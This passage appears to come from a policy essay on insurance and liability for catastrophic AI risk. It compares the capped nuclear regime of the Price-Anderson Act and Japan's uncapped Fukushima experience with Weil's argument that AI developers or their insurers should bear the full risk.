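Specialist insurers may still cover AI risks that general policies exclude. A specialist market for cyberattack insurance grew up after insurers excluded cyberattacks from general policies, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy for chatbot errors in 2025. If specialist insurers insist on testing models before they cover them, the exclusions could lead to more scrutiny of developers. For now, the exclusions mostly show that insurers do not think they can price the risk. A law that required full insurance might therefore stop frontier development altogether, and supporters who would welcome that result should defend the law as a ban.

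### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar refusal in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a large accident at a nuclear power plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy as much insurance as the market would sell and limited what they could owe beyond it. Today each plant carries about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing above that, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

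The scheme has handled compensation well so far, though it has never faced a disaster. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American plant. Because each operator would help to pay for the others' accidents, operators also have reasons to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute that inspects its members' plants.

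Weil rejects the scheme as a model for AI, because it leaves the public with the risk of the largest accidents. In the nuclear industry, strict regulation keeps plants safe, so the liability rules only have to compensate people. Nobody knows how to write equivalent rules for AI, and Weil therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the whole risk. (Weil presents this as a disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues, who mention the act only as an example of how legislators can change tort law.)

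The judgment-proof problem weakens this objection for the developer with $50 billion. With a $16 billion cap, the safeguard would save it $8 million a year instead of $25 million, but it would refuse to spend $200 million in either case. A cap would matter far more for a company that could pay $1 trillion, because its saving would fall from $500 million to $8 million. Congress would have the least reason to protect the largest developers.

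Sharing the cost would not close the gap either. If five developers each had to contribute $10 billion after a catastrophe at any of them, each would save $5 million a year when one of the five installed the safeguard. That might pay for some inspectors, but the group would save $25 million in total, the same as a single developer that could pay $50 billion.

Japan tried something closer to what Weil recommends. Its law made nuclear operators strictly liable without a cap, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar security for each site. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach its plant at Fukushima. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and in 2011 a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and led to three meltdowns. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80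 times the required security, and the company survived only because the government lent it the money. Some managers may not have believed the estimate. If so, a larger insurance requirement would have helped only if an insurer had taken the estimate more seriously.
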